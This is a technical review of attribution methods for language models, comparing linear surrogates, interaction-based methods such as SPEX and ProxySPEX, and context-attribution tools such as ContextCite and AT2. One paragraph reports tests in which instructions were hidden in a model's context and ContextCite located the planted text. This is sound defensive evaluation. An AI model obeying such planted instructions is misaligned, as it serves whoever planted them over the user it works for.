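Banzhaf values are the best linear fit to the model's output under uniform masks, so they score best by construction on a test that uses those masks. This makes the test unsuitable for choosing between LIME, Banzhaf and SHAP. It is much better suited to measuring how nearly additive the model's behaviour is over all masks.

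The more serious problem is that random masks almost never produce a text anyone would read. In a text of 100 words, only about 18 of the 10,000 masks would be expected to keep 65 words or more, and the chance that a given mask keeps 80 or more is less than one in a billion. A user therefore can't learn from this $R^2$ what happens when a review loses a sentence or a few words. The linear fit may be better on lightly edited copies, as it was for "not truly good", or worse if the full text contains an interaction that random masks usually break up.

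Half-masked texts can also create interactions between words. Suppose a classifier becomes unsure once a text contains many placeholders, and the first few placeholders matter less than later ones. The effect of removing a word then depends on how many others are missing, even if their meanings are unrelated. This lowers the linear $R^2$ just as a double negative would. In their 2026 article about the method, Butler and colleagues say LIME and Banzhaf are less faithful on sentiment because they fail to capture complex interactions between features. That is mathematically right, but the scores don't show how many of those interactions come from the language of the reviews and how many from the masking.

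DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can't process a 1,000-word review in one piece, and Kang and colleagues don't explain how they handled longer reviews. If they cut the reviews off at the limit, most words beyond it had no effect on the output. The last two sentiment rows would then describe the opening of each review, which might partly explain why the scores barely change above 256 words. The DROP results also don't quite match the description of the data, which lists six length groups, two of them with texts of about 32 words or fewer. The results cover five groups, all starting at 32 words or more.

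Kang and colleagues had an interest in linear methods doing badly, because they were proposing SPEX as the alternative. This matters less than it might seem for Banzhaf, because a linear fit estimated from tens of thousands of masks can't be made to look worse than it is on a given text. But they could choose the datasets, and they deliberately picked ones on which a model has to combine features. Linear surrogates might do much better on tasks that need only one fact, such as the Antarctic weather question in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' work.

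### Larger models and independent tests

A brief search found no independent repetition of this comparison on text, with models of any size. The closest follow-up, Butler and colleagues' *ProxySPEX*, is a useful check but not an independent one, because it shares most of its authors with SPEX.

They used somewhat larger models for question answering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on DROP, and kept DistilBERT for sentiment. The texts were longer on average, with 64–128 sentences for HotpotQA and 256–512 words for the other two tasks. The linear baseline was a lasso regression, and they left out SHAP because of its negative scores in the first paper. They also varied the number of training masks, from about 1,300 to 5,300 for a text with 100 features and from about 6,900 to 27,700 for one with 400. Each surrogate then predicted the model's output for 1,000 test masks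 per text.

The lasso's $R^2$ levelled off as the number of masks grew, while the $R^2$ of their interaction method kept rising. We would expect this if missing interactions, rather than too little data, limit the linear surrogate. The result also suggests that the limit is not specific to the three-billion-parameter model. But eight billion parameters is still small, both Llama models date from 2024, and the test masks were again uniform. Whether the best current models are more or less linear under masking is an open question. A stronger model might combine more facts, which would lower the linear $R^2$. It might also fill in missing words more easily, so that fewer deletions change its answer, which could raise or lower $R^2$.

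Outside this group of authors, Thies and colleagues report $R^2$ on random masks for 30 pairs of images and captions. Their model, CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image, and their surrogates include pairwise interactions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a linear surrogate would do on a review or a question.

### What an R² of 0.6 means for a user

$R^2$ is based on squared errors, so at an $R^2$ of 0.6 the surrogate's typical error is still $\sqrt{1 - 0.6} \approx 0.63$ times the standard deviation of the model's output. Reading 0.6 as "60% right" is therefore too generous. The table gives two more concrete measures for several values of $R^2$. The last column is the chance that the surrogate correctly predicts which of two randomly masked copies has the higher output, assuming that outputs and predictions roughly follow a normal distribution.

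| $R^2$ | Typical error, compared with always predicting the average | Pairs of copies in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 40% | 87% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 78% |
| 0.45 | 74% | 73% |
| 0.30 | 84% | 68% |

On a long film review, the linear surrogate cuts the typical error by a little over a third and orders about four in five pairs correctly. On a short DROP paragraph, it is only modestly better than no explanation. These figures apply to a surrogate with well-estimated weights, and a few hundred masks may not be enough to estimate them well.

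With enough masks, the estimate of a feature's average effect is accurate whether $R^2$ is 0.9 or 0.3. If "awesome" has a weight of 0.3 in a review with an $R^2$ of 0.6, the word raises the logit by 0.3 on average across random halves of the review. Deleting it from the complete review may not lower the logit by 0.3, and the 40% of the variation that the surrogate leaves unexplained need not come from an identifiable phrase that the explanation missed.

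The published averages are also a poor guide to any one text, because Kang and colleagues do not report how much $R^2$ varies within a group. A user can measure $R^2$ for a particular text by running the model on new random masks that were not used to fit the surrogate. With 500 such masks, an $R^2$ near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the user cares about small edits, the masks should keep around 90% of the features instead of half, both when fitting the surrogate and when testing it.

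## Experiments that add interactions to the linear model

In the groups of texts that Kang and colleagues tested, the Banzhaf surrogate left 16% to 71% of the variation unexplained, and interactions account for nearly all of it. Fitting a surrogate with interaction terms shows whether these interactions are mostly pairs, which a person could still read, or larger groups.

### Pairs, triples and larger groups

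Faith-Banzhaf, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced in 2023, is the Banzhaf regression with extra terms. It uses the same uniformly drawn masks, and up to order two it predicts

$$\hat f(m) = b + \sum_i w_i m_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, m_i m_j.$$

The product $m_i m_j$ is 1 only if the mask keeps both features, so $w_{ij}$ represents the interaction between the two. Order three adds a term for every triple, and so on. The order-one model is the Banzhaf surrogate.

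The table fits both versions to the earlier example "not truly good".

| Term | Linear fit | Fit with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| good | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| truly | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| not | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| good and truly | – | 1.50 |
| good and not | – | −3.50 |
| truly and not | – | 0.50 |
| $R^2$ | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The linear fit gave "good" and "truly" the same weight. When the model includes word pairs, "good" is the only word with much effect by itself, while "truly" strengthens it and "not" reverses it. A single word's weight now describes its effect when the other words are missing, not its average effect, so the −0.25 for "not" doesn't mean that the word hardly matters.

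Kang and colleagues fitted Faith-Banzhaf by ridge regression to every group of texts where they could compute it. The table shows $R^2$ on random masks as the highest interaction order increases.

| Task and features | Number of features | Linear | With pairs | With triples | With groups of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
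| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |

On film reviews, pair terms capture about 70% of what the linear surrogate misses, so a DistilBERT sentiment score for a short review is close to a sum of word effects and pair effects. On questions, they capture only 25% to 40%.

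For the shortest HotpotQA texts, the training masks cover most of the possible masks, so the increase in $R^2$ from adding each order of interaction is close to that order's true share of the variation. Single sentences account for 38% of the variation, pairs for 25%, triples for 14% and groups of four for 7%. The remaining 16% comes from interactions among five or more sentences.

This is more than the questions seem to require, since at most three sentences are enough to answer any of them. If the model simply needed three particular sentences, $R^2$ would be 0.43 for the linear model, 0.86 with pairs and 1 with triples. The measured scores start slightly lower and rise much more slowly. One reason could be repetition. If three sentences state one necessary fact and two others state a second, the answer depends on an interaction among all five. Another reason could be how the model reacts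 to a text full of gaps.

Adding interaction terms doesn't necessarily help if the regression weights the masks badly for this test. Faith-Shap has the same terms as Faith-Banzhaf but weights the masks as Kernel SHAP does. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, Faith-Shap scored −19.14 with pairs, −2.33 with triples and 0.73 with groups of four, while SHAP, which has no interaction terms, scored −1.09. This suggests that SHAP's negative scores come partly from how it weights the masks.

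### Why listing every interaction fails

The blank cells in the table of scores are there because the number of terms explodes.

| Features | Terms up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of four | Training masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 121 | 576 | 1,941 | 21,504 |
| 31 | 497 | 4,992 | 36,457 | 21,504 |
| 63 | 2,017 | 41,728 | 637,393 | 27,648 |
| 1,000 | about 500,000 | about 167 million | about 42 billion | 43,008 |

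A regression with more terms than masks can fit the training outputs perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Estimation error matters even when there are fewer terms than masks. With 31 sentences, a fit up to triples has almost a quarter as many terms as masks. In ordinary least squares, this would inflate the unexplained part by about 30%. The ridge penalty reduces the inflation, but the HotpotQA score of 0.72 may still be a few points too low.

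For texts of 64 to 127 words, a fit with pairs would have at most 8,129 terms, well below the number of masks. The obstacle here was computing time, so a pairwise fit for a 100-word review is slow but possible. Kang and colleagues also say that when the terms can all be listed, a lasso on the Fourier terms usually predicts better than Faith-Banzhaf, whose terms are products.

### How SPEX searches for the large terms

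SPEX avoids the list by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that they involve few features. It chooses its masks so that the outputs reveal which coefficients those are. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in all 256 possible ways. Combining two masks keeps a feature if exactly one of them keeps it.
2. Run the model on the 256 combinations and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of many coefficients of the full value function. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, it is roughly equal to that coefficient.
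3. Repeat with a chosen set of features flipped in every mask, so that kept features become removed and removed ones become kept. The coefficient of a subset $T$ keeps its size, but its sign changes if the flips include an odd number of the features in $T$.
4. Use the pattern of signs over many sets of flips to work out which features $T$ contains, and average the sums, after undoing the sign changes, to estimate the coefficient.
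5. Subtract that coefficient from every sum that contains it. Some of the remaining sums may now have only one large coefficient, so return to step 4 until no more can be identified.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of eight starting masks. Two large coefficients that share a sum in one set will probably fall into different sums in another.

The simplest way to identify $T$ is to flip one feature at a time, since the sign changes exactly when the flipped feature belongs to $T$. This takes 150 flips for a text of 150 words. SPEX needs only 40 because it takes its flips from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Including the unflipped masks, SPEX runs the model $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ times, compared with about 116,000 times for single flips.

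The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when smaller coefficients in the same sum act as noise. In these experiments, the basic decoder succeeds if the number of features in $T$ plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. A refined decoder, which gives less weight to doubtful signs, can sometimes do better. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so the evidence for SPEX comes from its test results.

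### SPEX's scores by length

The table gives SPEX's average $R^2$, its lead over the Banzhaf surrogate and the average number of terms it found.

| Task and features | Number of features | SPEX $R^2$ | Lead over linear | Terms found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 370 |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 209 |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 150 |
| | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 118 |
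| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 114 |
| | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 100 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 86 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 108 |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 96 |
| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 79 |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 73 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 56 |
| | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 59 |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 57 |
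| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 36 |

SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews isn't impressive, because it uses more than a third of all possible terms there and its surrogate is close to a complete record of the model's outputs. Its results on longer texts are more interesting. For reviews of over a thousand words, a SPEX surrogate with 82 terms predicts better than a linear surrogate with a weight for every word.

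SPEX does not always beat methods that fit every interaction up to a given size. On HotpotQA with 32–63 sentences, it scores 0.57, against 0.59 for Faith-Banzhaf with pairs. With 16–31 sentences, it scores 0.67, against 0.72 for Faith-Banzhaf with triples. SPEX scores higher on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 32–63 words.

SPEX's lead over the linear surrogate is smallest on DROP paragraphs of 256–511 words, at 0.48 against 0.44. On these paragraphs, the linear surrogate leaves 56% of the variation unexplained, and estimation error is far too small to account for that, so interactions must. SPEX misses most of them, presumably because they are numerous and individually small, or because they involve too many features. It also loses some accuracy by dropping the small weights of single words. The lead in every row is therefore a minimum estimate of how much of the variation comes from interactions.

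### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs of the model for one text. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs fewer because it first trains a stand-in for the model that takes little compute to run. It draws uniform masks, runs the language model on them, and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts an output by checking a series of conditions, such as whether *never* is present. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

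The trees are too complicated to read, but an algorithm can compute their Fourier coefficients exactly. It starts at the bottom of a tree and works upwards. At each question, it averages the coefficients of the two branches to get the coefficients that don't involve the feature being tested, and takes half their difference to get those that do.

For example, the invented scores for the double negative "never fails" were 3 with both words, −2 with only "never", −3 with only "fails" and 2 with neither. Suppose the tree splits on "never" first and "fails" second.

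| Branch | Constant | Coefficient of "fails" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "never" missing | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| "never" present | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Average of the branches | 0 | 0 |
| Half the difference | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The averages are the constant and the coefficient of "fails". The half-differences are the coefficients of "never" (−0.5) and of the pair (2.5). These match the earlier table.

ProxySPEX sums the coefficients across all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on film reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX then re-estimates the selected coefficients by regression on the original outputs, but only if cross-validation shows an improvement.

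The main comparison used 20 reviews, 50 HotpotQA questions and 50 DROP questions, all with long texts. ProxySPEX's lead over the linear surrogate, a lasso, widened as the number of masks grew, because the lasso's scores levelled off. The average gain in faithfulness across the datasets was roughly 15% to 25%, depending on the number of masks. Butler and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentages of the lasso's $R^2$ or percentage points. If the lasso scored 0.60, ProxySPEX would score 0.69 to 0.75 under the first reading and 0.75 to 0.85 under the second.

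It is also unclear which model answered the questions. The main text lists two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments. If the appendix is right, the lasso's plateau on questions is not evidence about a larger model.

Butler and colleagues showed that ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs on film reviews and captioned images, but they did not show this for questions. Fitting the trees takes time, so the reduction in total running time was smaller, about threefold for reviews and fivefold for images. In the same study, SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the largest numbers of masks, whereas Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beat linear surrogates even with few masks.

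### Large interactions usually contain smaller ones

ProxySPEX works well if interactions are nested, meaning that a large interaction among several features comes with large terms for some of the smaller groups within it. Tree fitting adds splits one at a time and favors those that reduce the error immediately. If two words matter only together, splitting on either one alone doesn't reduce the error, so the fitting procedure has no basis for starting with them.

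To check how common nesting is, Butler and colleagues took 20 examples each from sentiment classification and image captioning and ran SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. For each large term, they removed one feature at a time and counted how often the smaller set was also among the large terms. The average was above 80%, but this is partly automatic, because a single-feature term counts as fully nested whenever the constant is among the large terms. If half the terms were single features, an average of 80% would mean 60% for the interactions.

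In a second, more convincing measure, nearly 100% of the large terms could be built up one feature at a time so that every intermediate set was also a large term. Neither measurement covered question answering, where the high-order interactions are strongest.

Nesting partly helps linear explanations. If the words in an interaction also have large terms of their own, a linear surrogate will highlight at least some of them, but it won't show that they act together.

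Boosted trees do badly when the interactions aren't nested. They lost their advantage in a simulation where the value function consisted of ten random groups of five features with no smaller terms. SPEX doesn't need nesting, but it fails if there are too many large coefficients for its sums to separate.

### ProxySHAP and its correction

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues presented ProxySHAP, which, like ProxySPEX, fits boosted trees to a model's outputs on masked inputs. ProxySHAP is designed to estimate the Shapley or Banzhaf value of particular interactions as accurately as possible, whereas ProxySPEX searches for a short list of terms that predicts the output.

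ProxySHAP computes these values directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. This was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster in most of the paper's comparisons, with the largest savings for deep trees. The trees don't match the model perfectly, so their interaction values are biased. ProxySHAP can correct them by applying MSR, the difference-of-means estimator, to the trees' errors and adding the result. This works because each interaction in the model is exactly the sum of the corresponding interactions in the trees and in their errors.

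The correction removes bias but adds sampling noise, which can increase the total error. Suppose the trees' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and we estimate Banzhaf interactions from $M$ fresh uniform masks. For triples, each correction has a sampling variance of about $64\sigma^2/M$. A text of 100 words has 161,700 triples, so with 5,000 masks the corrections add about $2{,}070\,\sigma^2$ to the total squared error, while the bias they remove accounts for at most $64\sigma^2$. By the same calculation, correcting all pairs or all triples can reduce the total error only if there are more masks than interactions to correct.

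Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs and interactions up to order $k$, they advise using it only if the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In their tests with about 35,000 masks, the correction stopped helping for Banzhaf pairs at around 35 features. For Shapley triples, it made results worse above 30 features, even with many masks. It is therefore usually better left out for reviews and articles of ordinary length.

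ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX on most of 54 datasets, often by a large factor, but this is weak evidence about language models. Only one dataset consists purely of text. It contains film reviews with 14 features each, classified by DistilBERT. Each review has only 16,384 possible masks, few enough to compute the exact interaction values and compare the estimates with them. The discussion of the results gives no separate figures for these reviews. Most of the other datasets are tables, and in many of them the model being explained is also tree-based, which favours a tree-based stand-in. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage also holds for other models.

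The comparison may also put ProxySPEX at a slight disadvantage. It normally tunes its trees, but here it used default settings so that both methods would start from the same trees.

The test closest to ordinary text used 200 captioned images and the model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and caption tokens as features. Without the correction, ProxySHAP produced better explanations than ProxySPEX or a regression with pair terms, judged by how the output changed as the highest-ranked features were added or removed. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and didn't improve the explanations. The $R^2$ scores in these experiments compare the surrogate with always predicting zero instead of the average, so they can't be compared with the scores for reviews and questions.

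### When a linear fit is the better choice

At the GPT-4o prices quoted earlier, explaining a text with 100 features would cost over $60 with SPEX and roughly $3 to $11 with ProxySPEX, and more if the text is long. A linear surrogate can give usable weights from a few hundred masks, but a model with interactions fitted to so few masks is likely to pick up noise.

Interactions are also harder to read. Kang and colleagues name this as a limitation, as do Butler and colleagues, and both groups call for better ways to display interactions. A list of a hundred terms is a poor explanation, even if it is short compared with the number of possible terms. The size of an interaction also depends on how it is defined. In "not truly good", the interaction between "good" and "not" is −4 without "truly", −3 with it and −3.5 on average. A Fourier coefficient is even harder to interpret because it refers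 to whether the number of words kept is odd or even, and most readers would want it converted into effects of words being present together.

A linear fit is usually enough for short film reviews, where it predicts over 80% of the variation, and for questions whose answer depends on a single sentence. It also suits users who only need to know which features matter most on average. For a question that combines facts from several sentences, a fit that includes pairs of sentences is worth trying if the text has no more than about 60 sentences, since it then needs at most about 2,000 terms.

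For longer texts, the user can test whether interactions are worth including without running the model again. Banzhaf regression and ProxySPEX both use uniform masks, so the user can fit both to the same outputs and compare their $R^2$ on held-out masks. If ProxySPEX's trees score only a few points higher, the linear surrogate is nearly as accurate and easier to read. If they score much higher, the linear weights are still valid averages, but the explanation should list the largest interactions next to them.

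## Removing the top-ranked words and sentences

$R^2$ measures fit across all of a surrogate's predictions, but most people who read an explanation look only at the few words or sentences at the top. The removal test checks these by removing the $k$ features with the highest attributions, running the model again and measuring how far the output falls. A larger drop means the method found more influential features.

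Suppose a model answers a question from four sentences. Sentences A and B both state the answer, C gives a supporting clue and D is irrelevant. The answer gets 4 points if at least one of A and B remains, and another 3 if C remains. The Banzhaf values are 2 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D.

| Sentences removed | Top Banzhaf values | Drop | Most influential set | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
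| 1 | C | 3 | C | 3 |
| 2 | C and A | 3 | A and B | 4 |
| 3 | C, A and B | 7 | C, A and B | 7 |

The linear surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.81 here, but it fails to identify the most influential pair, A and B. It predicts a drop of only 4 from removing A and B, compared with 5 from removing A and C.

An explanation can also rank features well but predict outputs badly. If we double all the weights and adjust the constant to keep the average prediction correct, $R^2$ falls to 0. The ranking stays the same, so the result of the removal test does too. Wrongly scaled weights may partly explain SHAP's negative $R^2$ scores.

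The removal test also keeps most of the text. Removing the top five of 40 sentences leaves nearly 90% of it, so a surrogate fitted to half-masked text may do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How ContextCite works

The main evidence that linear surrogates can find influential sentences in question answering comes from ContextCite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the sentences of the context as features and explain the response one sentence at a time:

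1. Toss a fair coin for each context sentence to decide whether to delete it.
2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original statement given the remaining context, and convert it to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Repeat for 32 to 256 masks.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the results with a lasso penalty.
5. Use its weights as the attributions.

The same masked runs serve every statement in the response, so explaining a second statement costs very little.

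Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe their method as roughly LIME with equal weight on all copies. Because the masks are uniform, it is also a Banzhaf regression, except for the effect of the lasso. The lasso moves each weight towards zero by about the same small amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero, which barely changes the ranking of sentences with nonzero weights. The weights are rough estimates because the method uses only 32 masks.

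A small number of masks can therefore be enough if only a few sentences matter. To check whether few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted it as relevant if the statement's probability changed by a factor of at least two. They used news summaries and questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. The lasso also needed far fewer training masks than ordinary least squares to predict accurately on held-out masks.

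Sparse regression theory supports this. The number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Going from 100 sentences to 800 requires about 45% more masks if the number of relevant sentences stays the same, while doubling the number of relevant sentences requires twice as many.

However, single removals miss duplicates, so neither A nor B in the example above would count as relevant.

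### ContextCite's results

The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, whose contexts average 42 sentences; TyDi QA, which asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles averaging 166 sentences; and CNN/DailyMail, where the models summarised news articles averaging 32 sentences. The models were Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. For each statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the top one, three and five sentences and measured the drop in the statement's log-probability.

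They compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences:

- leave-one-out, the drop from removing that sentence alone
- the average attention the model pays to the sentence
- the size of the output's gradient with respect to the sentence
- the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the statement.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines, and more masks improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the scores only in charts. They report the same pattern for Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, for Llama-3-70B.

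No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes one sentence, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. If the effects of sentences added up, the same would be true when the test removes three or five sentences, so any lead ContextCite has in those tests must come from interactions between sentences. In the four-sentence example, leave-one-out gives A, B and D a score of 0, whereas the Banzhaf values rank both copies of the answer above the irrelevant sentence.

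ContextCite's regression also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few masks. So on this kind of text, Kernel SHAP has problems with the size of its predictions and, at least with few masks, also ranks sentences less accurately.

ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods in the removal test when the features were single words in DROP paragraphs. But its weights ranked randomly masked copies less accurately than they did when the features were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Either explanation would fit the low $R^2$ of linear surrogates on DROP.

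They also tested ContextCite on cases where the cause of the output was known in advance. They hid instructions in a context, such as a command to begin the answer with a certain phrase, and checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the top-ranked sentence described a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack, so the attribution was probably right. This test is easy for a linear surrogate, though, because a single piece of text has a very large effect.

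### Removing only a few units at a time

ContextCite deletes about half of the context in each copy. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that includes a version of LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME stays much closer to the original text because it removes at most a small, fixed number of units at once. It also uses only five or ten copies per unit, while the LIME package makes 5,000 copies however long the text is.

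For long contexts, MExGen first scores large units such as paragraphs. It then splits only the most influential ones into sentences, and the most influential sentences into phrases or words. For a text of ten paragraphs, each with five sentences of twenty words, scoring all 1,000 words separately would take 10,000 copies at ten per word. Splitting only one paragraph and then one of its sentences would take a few hundred.

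MExGen also works with models that return only text. It has the model write a new answer for each copy and measures how similar that answer is to the original answer. This partly solves the problem of answers that keep their meaning but change their wording, though in the paper's illustration "She was born in Houston" scores only 0.4 against "She was born and raised in Houston". Even so, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

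On summarisation and question answering, they report that MExGen was more faithful than the available alternatives, including asking a language model, even one as capable as DeepSeek-V3, to rank the parts of the context it had relied on. The result doesn't show how much a linear surrogate loses by leaving out interactions, because C-LIME, one of the attribution methods MExGen can use, is itself a linear surrogate. MExGen can also use leave-one-out or a variant of SHAP.

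### Learning attributions from attention

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for every new response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that avoids most of this computation. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token when the model writes the next one. Some heads give more weight to the facts behind an answer and others to unrelated words, so a plain average over all heads is unreliable. AT2 learns one coefficient per head and scores a sentence by summing the attention it receives from each head, weighted by these coefficients.

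The coefficients come from removal experiments. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 training examples, ran the model on 32 random masks of each (64,000 runs in total), and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects of masking. Explaining a new response then takes less than half as long as a single run. Compared with ContextCite, the time saved makes up for the training after about 2,000 explanations if ContextCite uses 32 masks, or about 250 if it uses 256.

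In tests that removed the top five sentences or tokens, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's regression fitted on a substantial number of masks. The tests used 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and summaries. AT2 also worked when its training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task itself.

In a second comparison, the model answered HotpotQA questions again with only the highest-ranked passages in its context. Its answers improved more with AT2's ranking than with ContextCite's, which was fitted on 32 masks. Some of this advantage probably comes from averaging over many training examples, since a regression on so few masks is noisy. None of it can come from modelling interactions, because AT2 also gives each sentence a single weight.

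AT2 is trained to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. Its attributions may therefore be good for ranking sentences but useless for predicting how far the output will fall when sentences are removed, unless the user rescales them.

### Faster leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, which is expensive for a large model and a long context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

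- Store the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed sentence, so that it doesn't have to process that text again.
- Remove whole paragraphs first, and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter.
- Measure the drops with a small model from the same family, either for all sentences or to decide which ones to test with the large model.

The full combination was more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out. The small models were good substitutes for the large one. On HotpotQA, the effects of removing sentences, measured on Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of 0.94 with those measured on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those measured on a 1-billion-parameter model.

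Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also compared AttriBoT with ContextCite on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. AttriBoT was equally accurate and used orders of magnitude less compute. But they defined accuracy as finding the sentences with unusually large leave-one-out effects on the 70-billion-parameter model, which favours methods that approximate leave-one-out. If ContextCite gives a high weight to a sentence that has a duplicate elsewhere, this counts as an error, although the sentence may well have contributed to the answer.

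Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, fade parts of the prompt out gradually instead of deleting them, and estimate every leave-one-out effect from derivatives of the output in random directions. If the higher derivatives shrink quickly enough, a condition they call stability, the number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. It grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}/\epsilon$ as the error $\epsilon$ shrinks, and they prove that no method of this type can do better by more than a constant factor. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives about 215, which must be multiplied by an unspecified constant, so any saving in evaluations is for long prompts.

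Liaw and colleagues tested their method on one prompt with 12 passages, using a model with a billion parameters. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect exactly and applied the new method to the 11 irrelevant passages. They call this a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages it may be quicker to remove each one directly. They argue that surrogates such as ContextCite can fail when passages interact, but they don't compare the two methods. Their guarantee also covers only leave-one-out effects, which miss duplicated facts even when the estimates are exact.

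### Choosing a set of features with interactions

In one of ContextCite's HotpotQA examples, the question is which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The four highest attributions, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5, went to two sentences about the album, one about the artist's career and one about his work with King Crimson. These scores don't show which sentences the model needed together and which overlapped.

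A surrogate with interaction terms can account for this when used to choose what to remove. In the four-sentence example at the start, its weights are 4 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, with an interaction of −4 between A and B. It correctly predicts that removing A and B lowers the score by 4 and that removing A and C lowers it by 3, so it selects the right pair, A and B.

Butler and colleagues tested this on long film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images. For ProxySPEX and SPEX, which both fit interactions, they used an optimisation program to find the set of features whose removal should change the surrogate's prediction most. For the linear surrogate, a lasso, they chose features by the size of their coefficients. They then removed each set and measured the change in the model's output as a share of the original output.

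Removing the sets that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by linear methods. For example, if removing the lasso's set changed the output by 50%, removing ProxySPEX's would change it by more than 60%. Part of the gap could come from how the lasso's features were selected. If they were selected by absolute value, a set may mix positive and negative words, whose effects partly cancel when both are removed.

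SPEX did better than the lasso only on film reviews. Butler and colleagues explain that it had too few masks on the other three datasets. The number of masks also matters for ProxySPEX's result, because every method had about 5,300 masks for a text with 100 features, more than 20 times ContextCite's largest number. The experiment shows that interactions help to find influential sets when a user can run the model thousands of times, but not whether they would help with 32 or 256 runs.

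### When the evidence is duplicated

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesize that their linear surrogate will have trouble when many sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. They don't test this. Such repetition is likely to be common in practice, since a search system that retrieves several documents on one topic will often return the same fact more than once.

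A Banzhaf regression gives duplicates some credit, whereas leave-one-out gives them none. If C-LIME removes at most three sentences at a time and four sentences in the context each state the answer, every shortened context still contains the answer. AttriBoT tests paragraphs first, which can discard both copies of a fact if they are in different paragraphs, because removing either paragraph alone changes little.

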